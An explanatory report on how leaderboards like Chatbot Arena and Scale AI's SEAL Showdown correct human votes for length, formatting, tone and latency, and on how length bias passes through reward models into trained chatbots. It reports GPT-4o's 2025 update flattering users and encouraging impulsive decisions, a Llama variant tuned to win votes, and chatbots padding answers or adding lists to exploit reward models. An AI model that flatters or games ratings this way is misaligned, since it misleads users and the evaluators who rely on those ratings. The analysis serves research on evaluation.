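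A study covered by the MIT article on rankings found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would seldom have this effect, but the result shows that the top model's lead can be small.

In the new ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell and the Claude models rose, as LMSYS expected. These changes aren't independent evidence that the correction is right, because users' anecdotes had prompted the analysis and LMSYS did not compare the adjusted scores with a separate measure of quality.

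### Padding and substance

LMSYS acknowledges that the main weakness of its correction is that the data are observational, since nobody assigned answers to be long or short. When a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer gets longer and is also more likely to be right, so length can be confounded with quality.

The length weight of 0.249 could therefore reflect a preference for length itself or for the useful detail in longer answers. Suppose one model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rival's, and the two are otherwise equal. If voters like length for its own sake, Arena should deduct the 43 points. If the extra length is useful detail, the model earned its 56% win rate with better answers, and the correction penalizes it for them. The lengths and votes are the same in both cases, so more data of this kind would not help to tell them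 apart.

Longer answers probably win votes partly because they are more helpful and partly because voters favor length itself. If so, the uncorrected ranking overrates wordy models and the corrected one underrates them. Someone choosing a model can look at both rankings and be wary of any comparison that differs between them.

The correction also assumes that extra length has the same value whether a model is writing more than usual or always writes at length. The regression estimates the weight for length mainly from whether a model does better when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. It can't use a wordy model's frequent wins, because the model's own score already accounts for them. Arena then applies this weight to lasting differences in length between models. A model may write more than usual because it has more to say, while a model that always writes at length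 may be padding, so one weight can't be right for both.

The same weight also applies to every request and every voter, so the average hides disagreements like those Zhang and colleagues found about verbosity. When Arena added new models to its search leaderboard in August 2025, it noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat. It returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for search while it studied the difference.

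In 2024 LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. These would address the problem directly because the experimenter would choose which answers are long, so length would no longer depend on how much information a model could provide.

### An experimental Llama and its tone

A developer can deliberately tune a model's style to win votes. In April 2025, Arena's leaderboard included such a model, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta released a different version to the public.

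On 8 April, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Arena's account of the dispute. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had interpreted the site's policy differently from what Arena expected of developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to test the version that Meta had put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and changed its rules. The model's name had always included the word "Experimental", but readers could not tell from it what the experiment was.

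The same month, the site, by then called LMArena, extended style control to cover emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* counted the emojis in each answer and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone on five levels, from very negative to very positive. After the correction for style, emojis and tone, the experimental Llama and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that presentation accounted for part of Llama's appeal.

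Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%, but those figures also reflect other differences between the answers. In the regression, length had a weight of 0.238, and every tone's weight was less than a fifth that size. Very positive answers had a weight of 0.029, and negative ones −0.043. The weight for emojis was practically zero (−0.004), so emojis alone don't seem to have won votes once the regression accounted for length and tone.

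The tone users prefer also depends on the prompt. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask the chatbot to "roast" them and prefer a harsher roast. A single penalty for negativity would lower a model's score for doing what the user asked. The researchers acknowledge that this analysis, like the one for length, is observational and that cheerful answers may be better in other ways.

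Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama problem. A developer may have a model listed shortly before its release only after confirming in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

Developers can still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results in private, so they may pick one that scored well by luck. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would then be rated about 17 points too high on average. Arena marks a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release, and these fresh votes remove the error. But Arena also shares conversations from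 these tests with the developer, who can learn from them what voters like. Fresh votes would not remove that advantage, because the model really would be better at winning votes. Style control would correct for it only if it came from a feature that Arena had included.

### What Arena corrects for now

Style control began as an optional view. By August 2025 it was apparently the default for at least some leaderboards, since Arena announced search rankings without style control as an exception. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on an independent tracking site, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 the "default view". Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's rank depends on it. LMArena has also released its ranking code, with a worked example of the style correction.

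Arena no longer lets models share a rank. Each model also has a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank consistent with the confidence intervals. The spread makes it easier to see when a change of several places means little.

In May 2026 Arena used the same regression technique to correct for two biases unrelated to writing style. Since March it had been interrupting 10% of its one-to-one chats with a comparison between two randomly sampled models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias so that neither would affect a model's score.

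The correction for position is easier to justify than the one for length, because being on the left can't make an answer better. It is less clear whether the company term is justified. A model may have an unfair advantage if it continues a conversation in a familiar style, but the user may also have chosen that company's model because it suited the task.

In July 2026, Arena took another approach to substance by measuring one part of it, factual accuracy. It labelled over 2 million factual claims from real conversations and built a ranking that combines votes with accuracy. Arena gives accuracy a weight of 25% by default, so a model is very unlikely to reach the top if it is often wrong, or if it is always right but unhelpful. The ranking is optional and appears in a menu called "Corrections", according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

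A correct claim still counts as correct in a long answer, so these labels avoid one problem with penalising length. They don't measure whether an explanation is clear or leaves out what the user needed, and those qualities are the most easily confused with length.

### AutoEval's automatic votes

A new model used to wait days for enough votes to get a reliable score. Since 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a system called AutoEval has provided an earlier estimate. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' comparisons and lets it vote in their place. Arena describes four steps:

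1. Take real prompts and answers from recent human comparisons.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts, replacing one of the two answers in each pair.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and turn the difference into a probability of winning.
4. Combine these automatic votes with the human votes on other models, and calculate the new model's score by the usual ranking method.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so an answer that scores 0.4 points higher gets 0.6 of a win. This split vote has less random error than a single human vote. Arena labels the resulting scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

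To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. A high correlation is easier to achieve when the models differ widely in ability, but AutoEval also did well on closer comparisons. It chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15.

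These results show that the reward model predicts votes well, including the voters' mistakes. Arena doesn't mention length or formatting when it describes AutoEval, and says only that the scores come from exactly the same ranking method as the human scores. On a style-controlled leaderboard, that would mean adding style terms to the regression after the reward model has predicted the votes. The reward model learns from the original votes, so if voters favour longer answers, it probably will too.

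A later correction works only if length affects the reward model's scores and the voters' choices to the same degree. OpenAI's reward model for summaries favoured length more than people did. Suppose the regression on human votes gives length a weight of 0.25, but the reward model's choices imply a weight of 0.35. A new model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would keep 0.10 of unearned log odds after the correction, or about 17 points. That is more than the gap at which AutoEval always picked the better model in Arena's test. The close match with human rankings makes an error of this size unlikely for most models, but a model with unusually long answers could be an exception. Arena could check by fitting the length term separately to human and automatic votes on the same pairs.

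## SEAL Showdown's blind comparisons inside real conversations

Scale AI, the data-labelling company that recruited HelpSteer2's annotators, wanted votes from people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes, whereas Arena's visitors come to compare models and some type test questions. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes Scale AI's chat app, which offers models from several developers and occasionally interrupts a conversation with a blind comparison. The users are contributors on Scale AI's Outlier platform, who get the app free for everyday tasks, as Gu explains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (2025). Voting is voluntary and unpaid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

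### A vote in mid-conversation

A comparison takes five steps:

1. While a user is chatting with a model of their choice, the app offers a comparison.
2. The user accepts or skips it before seeing either answer.
3. Two unnamed answers stream side by side. One comes from the model the user was already talking to, which Scale AI calls the "in-flow" model, and the other comes from a rival.
4. The user chooses "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".
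5. The app reveals the names, and the conversation continues from the winning answer. After a tie, it continues from the current model's answer. The app nudges the user to switch to the winner but doesn't force them to.

The timing of the skip button matters because people who could skip after reading might drop the pairs in which both answers were bad or tediously long, which would skew the remaining votes. Some skew probably remains, because users in a hurry are more likely to skip. The technical report gives no skip rate.

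Continuing the conversation from the winning answer also gives voters a reason to choose carefully, since a careless vote can leave them with the worse answer. But it may distort ties. A user who slightly prefers the rival's answer but wants to stay with the current model can press "both good", and the data would not distinguish this vote from real indifference. The ranking counts either kind of tie as half a win for each model.

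### Choosing the rival

The user's own choice of model supplies half of every pair. If the app simply drew a rival at random, the most popular models would dominate the data, and GPT-4.1 was much more popular than the rest. Scale AI therefore chooses pairs first and looks for users afterwards. It gives each pair a probability of selection proportional to:

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

Here *n* is the number of times the pair has already come up, and V is the estimated variance of its win rate. The formula measures how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. If two pairs have the same V, a pair with 25 comparisons is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 100.

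Scale AI draws a pool of pairs this way and gives each pair to someone who is chatting with either of its models. A pair of little-used models may go unassigned until one of their few users is chatting, so the final mix doesn't match the formula exactly, but it is spread across models much more evenly than usage is. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* leaderboard page later listed 26 models with about 7,400 to 23,800 votes each.

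When a popular model is compared with an unpopular one, the user is probably still more likely to have been talking to the popular one. If people favour the model they are used to, this will give popular models an advantage unless the ranking corrects for it.

### Length and rank

An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was that much shorter. If it made little difference which answer was on the left, the remaining 13% were presumably ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. These raw rates don't account for how complete the answers were.

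Scale AI adds length, Markdown formatting and loading time to the Bradley–Terry regression, much as Arena adds style terms. The table shows how some models' ranks changed with each correction. Models can share a rank, as they could on Arena in 2024.

| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
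| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models fell in the ranking after the correction for length because they wrote the longest answers. Scale AI's November 2025 update, *SEAL Showdown: Insights from GPT-5*, included more models and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro 1st without style control and 12th with it.

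OpenAI's o3 rose to 5th when the regression corrected only for Markdown, because o3, like o4-mini, often returned plain text through the API, and Scale AI displayed it unchanged. Voters may therefore have marked o3 down for missing formatting that a short instruction could have added.

### Do people prefer slower answers?

In the regression with all three style terms, answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale AI suspects that users don't like waiting but associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. It also acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. As with length, the delay could come from useful work, such as longer reasoning, in which case the correction would penalise the model for that work.

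Experiments give mixed support to the idea that waiting itself impresses people. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice, and delayed the first word of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful than the slower groups did. Participants often took the delay for deliberation, although the long waits made some frustrated or doubtful about the system's reliability. Each participant experienced only one delay and never chose between two answers, so the task differed from a Showdown vote. In a study of spoken conversations, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people rated slower agents as less competent, and 31 of 54 participants favoured the agents with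 the shortest delay, 1.5 seconds.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides a closer test, using 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a blind arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. Congestion at the companies hosting the models slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Answers that took longer than usual for their length didn't win detectably more often, and the estimates rule out a gain in win rate of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. A slow first exchange did make users less likely to ask a second question, an effect that votes can't capture when both answers are slow.

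The way the text appeared had a much larger effect. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which streamed onto the page, or replayed a stored one, which appeared almost at once. The 265 answers that appeared both ways won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. Voters also called the replayed answers superficial and incorrect more often. The site's designers had expected voters to prefer faster answers.

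These results make it less likely that Showdown's users were rewarding the wait itself. Slow answers probably differed from fast ones in some way that the regression didn't measure. Scale AI's rankings of GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort fit this reading. More reasoning normally means a longer wait, but the slower versions ranked no higher without style control, where the three placed 18th, 18th and 20th. With style control, they placed 14th, 19th and 21st, though the correction for loading time may account for some of that wider gap. Higher effort can also change what the model writes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

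### What voters can still recognise

Blinding is harder in Showdown than in a fresh Arena chat because the voter has already read replies from one of the two models. If that model normally starts answering within a second and one of the two answers takes ten, the user can guess that the slower one came from the other model. The current model may also reuse headings and phrases from its earlier replies, or continue a plan it proposed three turns ago, while the other model has to pick up a conversation it didn't shape.

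These leaks are inferences from the design, and the technical report includes no test of whether voters could recognise their current model. A simple test would be to ask a sample of voters, just after they vote and before the names appear, which answer they think came from the model they had been using. If the blinding works, they should be right about half the time.

To deal with any advantage for the current model, Scale AI puts an in-flow term in the regression, alongside a constant that absorbs any preference for one side of the screen. Leaving out the style terms, it can be written as:

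log odds that the left answer wins = score gap between the models + *s* + *g* × F

*F* is 1 if the left answer comes from the current model and −1 if the right one does. The weight *g* measures the average advantage of being the current model, and the constant *s* accounts for the side on which an answer appears. The technical report doesn't give a value for *g*.

A single value of *g* removes only the advantage that all current models share. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's regular users recognise its style and favour it by 0.4 log odds, while B's users show no such preference for B. A regression on comparisons between the two would set *g* to 0.2 and put A's score 0.2 above B's, which is about 35 Elo points. The ranking would therefore still count half of A's unearned advantage as quality. Giving each model its own in-flow weight would solve this but require more votes.

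In March 2026 Scale AI extended the method to speech, where blinding is more obviously at risk because users know the voice they have been talking to. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during a comparison, the app gives the current model a different voice and gives the rival a voice of the same gender. The app also holds both answers until each model has produced its first token, so if one model needs 1 second and the other 6, both start after 6 seconds.

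Starting both answers at the same time hides the initial delay, but one may still stream faster than the other. The faster model may also have generated five seconds of text before the answers appear. If the page displayed that text in one block, the compar:IA results suggest that voters could penalize the model for it.

In the regression for Voice Showdown, the current model had almost no advantage. Being the current model had a weight of 0.01 when people spoke and read text answers, which would raise an even chance of winning to only 50.25%, and about 0 when they listened to spoken answers. Gosai and colleagues say this validates the voice swap. But the weight was also near zero for text answers, which had no voice to swap, so the swap may not be the reason. An average near zero could also come from a mix of users who are loyal to their model and users who are tired of it. Arena did find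 a bias of this kind in its own mid-chat comparisons, so other collectors can't assume their voters are neutral.

### Why a voice model lost

Voice Showdown interrupts fewer than 5% of spoken prompts and avoids those shorter than 5 seconds, as well as greetings and fillers such as "okay". When both answers are spoken, users must hear at least 3 seconds of each before they vote. They then say why they disliked the loser and can tick more than one reason:

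- The model misheard what they said.
- Its answer was insufficient.
- It sounded worse.

These reasons don't affect the ranking, but developers can use them to decide what to fix. Mishearing accounted for 51% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5, while Qwen 3 Omni lost mainly because of how it sounded. The reasons also change during a conversation. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI*, poor content made up 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn onwards. A test that used only opening questions would therefore understate how often poor content causes failures.

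As with HelpSteer's written justifications, though, the stated reason may not be the real one. Someone who disliked a voice might tick "insufficient" for a complete answer. Voice does affect the vote. Gu, Gosai and Siegel report in their *Voice Showdown* post (2026) that one model's most successful voice won 30 percentage points more often than its least successful, although the same model generated the answers. Complaints about mishearing are the easiest to verify, since a reviewer with the recording can check what the user said.

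Layout influenced even some of the spoken comparisons, because a transcript appeared beside the audio. The weight for Markdown was 0.31 for text answers and 0.07 for spoken ones. Correcting for length and formatting moved xAI's Grok Voice from 36 points behind the leader to 9. None of the three reasons covers length or layout, so a voter swayed by either would have to tick something else or explain in the optional comment box.

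### Whose deployment does this match?

Showdown's text prompts are mostly conversation, factual questions and writing requests. Coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%, and most prompts need no more than a high-school or undergraduate education to answer. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the prompts. The mix suits a general-purpose assistant much better than a programming tool. Spoken prompts are even less technical, with chitchat and open questions making up almost three quarters of them and no technical task reaching 3%.

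The mix of prompts affects the ranking. Thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give them an overall lead. In the November update, DeepSeek-R1 ranked 6th on coding prompts and 17th on the rest. Some of that difference may come from the smaller number of coding votes, since fewer votes widen the confidence intervals and let more models share the higher ranks. A team whose users send a different mix of prompts could reweight the votes, but only if the data contain enough prompts of the kind those users send.

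Scale AI describes its voters as casual users. About 60% of them had voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of the total, so a few enthusiasts did not decide the ranking. Scale AI also verifies users and allows each person one account. But the voters came to the app through Scale AI's network of annotators, so even those who vote rarely may not be ordinary users of AI, and some may judge answers by habits they learned at work.

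Showdown's users are also young and well educated. Their median age is 31, and by the report's figures nearly nine in ten have been to college or are there now. The report puts the share with a college degree at 88.6%, but that is too high because it includes the "college" group (32.0% of users), which counts people who are still enrolled. The report describes the two groups above it, which make up 56.6% of users, as holding advanced or professional degrees, but one of them includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job.

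These differences could matter to a developer whose customers differ from Showdown's users. Gu reports that Gemini tied with ChatGPT and Claude for the lead among users over 50 but not among younger ones, and did better with people who wrote in languages other than English. 64.8% of prompts were in English.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) instead reports a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups. Participants chose their own topics and had to exchange at least three turns with the models. This design gives more control over who votes, but participants were choosing topics for a study, whereas Showdown's users already had something they wanted to do. Like Showdown, the French site has less control over who votes, and *compar:IA* (2026) treats its ranking as indicative because the prompts, the user population and people's decision to take part influence the votes.

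Scale AI tested whether interrupting conversations explained GPT-5's poor results by asking annotators to write prompts specifically to compare it with other models. Across more than 800 comparisons, GPT-5 still lost most of its contests with 11 of the 12 opponents. Staged prompts led to much the same conclusion as natural ones for this model, so real use may not be necessary for every finding.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o's flattery

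Collecting feedback during real use makes the prompts more realistic, but people can still reward the wrong things. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These buttons rate single answers rather than comparing pairs, but they do record what people thought of answers to their own prompts during real use. OpenAI believes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and suspects that other changes,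 including one to the use of memory, also contributed. The account includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the size of that data's effect is unknown.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. The two can differ because people may enjoy agreement when they read it and regret it only after acting on the advice.

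The same thing could happen in a blind comparison. Someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may choose the answer that takes their side. Showdown's style control has no term for agreeing with the user, so any advantage a model gains by agreeing would stay in its score. Measuring that advantage would require a separate rating or test for flattery. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding such tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over such problems even when user trials look good.

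## How a preference for longer answers passes from votes into a trained model

Longer answers won more often in OpenAI's summary comparisons, on Arena and in Showdown. An analyst can correct a ranking for length after voting, but a chatbot trained on the votes keeps what it learned from the reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the preference for length through each stage of training. Its experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters from early 2023, so the figures are dated, but later attempts to correct for length still build on that work.

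### Three datasets from 2023

The team chose public datasets whose labels came from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the labels came from its instructions rather than from anyone's judgment of the answers. For example, an answer written after an instruction to be unhelpful counts as the loser.

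For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot that scored highly on it.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
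| Chatbot's average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward that length did not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. Even as scored by the reward model, the chatbot had hardly improved at writing answers of a given length, and most of the gain came from writing longer ones.

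The figures for WebGPT and Stack are uncertain because answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so few length bands contained answers from both stages. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot. The pattern was similar, with shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit at the start, which may be why training had to raise the score in other ways.

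Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward models away and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Nonsense of the right length would have earned the full reward, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot kept the text readable. The team compared the results using AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models. The table shows how often these judges preferred each alternative to the starting chatbot.

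| Compared with the starting chatbot | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Starting chatbot, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The simulated judges may themselves favor longer answers, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the chatbots trained on length alone did better than the longest-of-eight method while writing shorter answers. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the chatbots had to write more descriptively to make their answers longer. Without the penalty, their win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. By this measure, training on tens of thousands of preference labels added little beyond what training on length alone achieved.

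### How a small skew grows

The longer answer won only 55.7% of WebGPT's comparisons, but the reward model's scores closely followed length, and the chatbot's answers more than doubled in length after training.

The preference for length grows partly in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero, so the model never learned what set the winning answer apart. When it did predict a winner confidently, it usually picked the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Length is easy to detect and slightly useful for predicting the winner, so it can dominate the scores when better reasons for preferring an answer are hard to learn.

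Reinforcement learning then adds to the effect. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, it changes the probability of each answer according to a standard formula:

probability after training ∝ probability before × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, as in DPO. Suppose the lengths of the chatbot's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and each extra token adds *w* to the reward. Under the formula, the average length then rises by *w* × *s*² / β.

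If each extra token added 0.001 to the reward (an invented figure), an answer 50 tokens longer than its rival would win 51.2% of the time, which an analyst could easily miss in a few thousand votes. With an invented standard deviation of 50 tokens in answer length and the team's β of 0.04, the average answer would still grow by 62.5 tokens at the optimum. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but the calculation shows that a weak preference in the votes doesn't guarantee a small change in the chatbot. DPO also lengthened the answers in all three settings.

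A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from even less data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with 71,600 pairs labelled by GPT-4, from which they had removed every example with bold type or lists. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for one kind of formatting, and always marked the formatted answer as the winner. A reward model trained without the additions preferred the version with a list in 51% of test pairs. Adding about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and about 500 pairs (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, 500 pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. Chatbots trained with the biased reward models then used more of the favoured formatting, since adding a list is easier than improving the content.

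Formatting was the only thing a model could learn from the added pairs. In ordinary votes, differences in formatting are mixed with differences in content, so 500 of those would probably teach a weaker habit. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't dismiss a biased batch of labels just because it is under 1% of the data.

### Data with almost no skew

Not every dataset favours length so clearly. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen texts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected ones. By contrast, in about 50,000 Arena votes that the formatting study analysed, the winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160. Adding length as a separate input to Oprea and Bâra's best reward model raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, while a toxicity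 score raised it to 78%. They didn't test length by itself, but it evidently separates chosen from rejected answers poorly in the Anthropic data.

A small average difference in length can hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where the harmless reply is often a short refusal. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and training on that reward did not make answers longer. If people prefer longer replies when a request is ordinary and shorter ones when it is dangerous, the two preferences may largely cancel in the average, but a reward model that reads the prompt can learn both. An analyst should therefore check length separately for each kind of request before concluding that a dataset is free of length bias.

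### Balancing the data

The most direct correction is to remove the skew from the training data. Suppose the winner is about 20 tokens longer in 700 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 500. Length-balanced sampling drops 200 of the 700 at random and balances the pairs at every other size of difference in the same way, so that guessing the winner by length does no better than chance on average.

Balancing the data by length worked well on Stack. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained chatbot's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training. The simulated judges still preferred them to the ordinary trained chatbot's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned very little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

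Singhal and colleagues got better accuracy with a method that ignored length. They added pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question, which made relevance easy to learn. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length, to 0.35, and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%. The chatbot's answers then fell from 230 tokens to 139, and the judges rated them about the same. On RLCD, the same method made the chatbot's answers longer and worse.

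A developer can also balance the data partially. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the share of training pairs in which the winner is longer with this formula, where *f* is the original share and τ is a setting:

new share = e^(*f*/τ) / (e^(*f*/τ) + e^((1 − *f*)/τ))

If the longer answer won 60% of the pairs, a τ of 1 reduces the share to 55%. A higher τ brings it closer to 50%, but a τ well below 0.5 makes the imbalance worse.

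### Penalising length

Balancing discards data, so a developer may prefer to keep all the votes and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with each token in the answer. The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. When Singhal's team tried it, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated judges preferred the model with the longer answers 56% of the time.

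The data-selection study put its penalty inside the reward model's training formula instead:

penalty for each vote = −log σ(score gap − ρ × length difference)

Both differences are the winner's value minus the loser's, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then subtracted the same ρ × length difference when they used the scores. The final score gap is therefore the same quantity that training fitted to the votes, so a reward model that learned the votes perfectly would reproduce their full length bias. The researchers report worse results with ρ at zero, so the term had some effect, presumably because training stopped before the model fully compensated for it.

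The correction is more reliable if the length term is included during training and then dropped when the scores are used, as in OpenAI's and Arena's regressions. A reward model can do something similar by giving each answer two scores.

### Splitting the reward

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained a reward model to produce a quality score and a length score. Part of its training formula is:

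|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

Training minimizes this, which pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards a correlation of 1. ODIN, an earlier method, also separates the two scores and suppresses length equally for every request.

The researchers think that equal treatment is a mistake. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may welcome a long answer, they argue, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants the reason and little else. They therefore added a third component, which reads only the request and decides how much length should count:

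score = quality score + weight for this request × length score

In an invented example, an answer's total score is its quality score plus its length score multiplied by a weight. A long answer scores 1.0 for quality and 2.0 for length, and a short one scores 1.2 and 0.5. The long answer wins by 2.0 to 1.45 when the weight is 0.5, but the short one wins by 1.2 to 1.0 when the weight is 0.

They compared their adaptive model with an uncorrected one, one trained on balanced data, and ODIN. All four used WebGPT's votes.

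| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, "length-sensitive" pairs | Failures, "length-neutral" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failures on pairs that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive, meaning that the request calls for a long answer. But Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing answer lengths, not by reading the requests, and apparently counted a pair as length-sensitive when the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one. If so, a rule that always picked the longer answer would fail on none of the length-sensitive pairs and all of the others. Any method that relies less on length would tend to do worse on the length-sensitive pairs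 and better on the others, whatever the users wanted.

The loss of 3 to 4 points in overall accuracy is harder to dismiss, but it has two possible explanations. Longer answers may have contained more useful detail, or voters may have rewarded padding. If they rewarded padding, a good correction should make the model less accurate at predicting their votes.

The trained chatbots provide better evidence for the adaptive method. The adaptive method's chatbot wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the uncorrected one. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37% of the time and the uncorrected chatbot's 28%, with ties in the rest. GPT-4o may favor longer answers, but that would have counted against the adaptive method's shorter ones. The chatbot trained on balanced data averaged only 125 tokens, winning 25% of its comparisons and losing 45%. ODIN's chatbot averaged 206 tokens, winning 28% and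 losing 31%.

Across four discussion forums, the adaptive model also relied more on length where length correlated more closely with people's ratings. Four forums are too few to establish much, and following people's ratings more closely isn't always an improvement. The component that sets the weight learns from the same votes as the rest of the model, so if people reward padding on open-ended questions, it will learn to reward padding there too.

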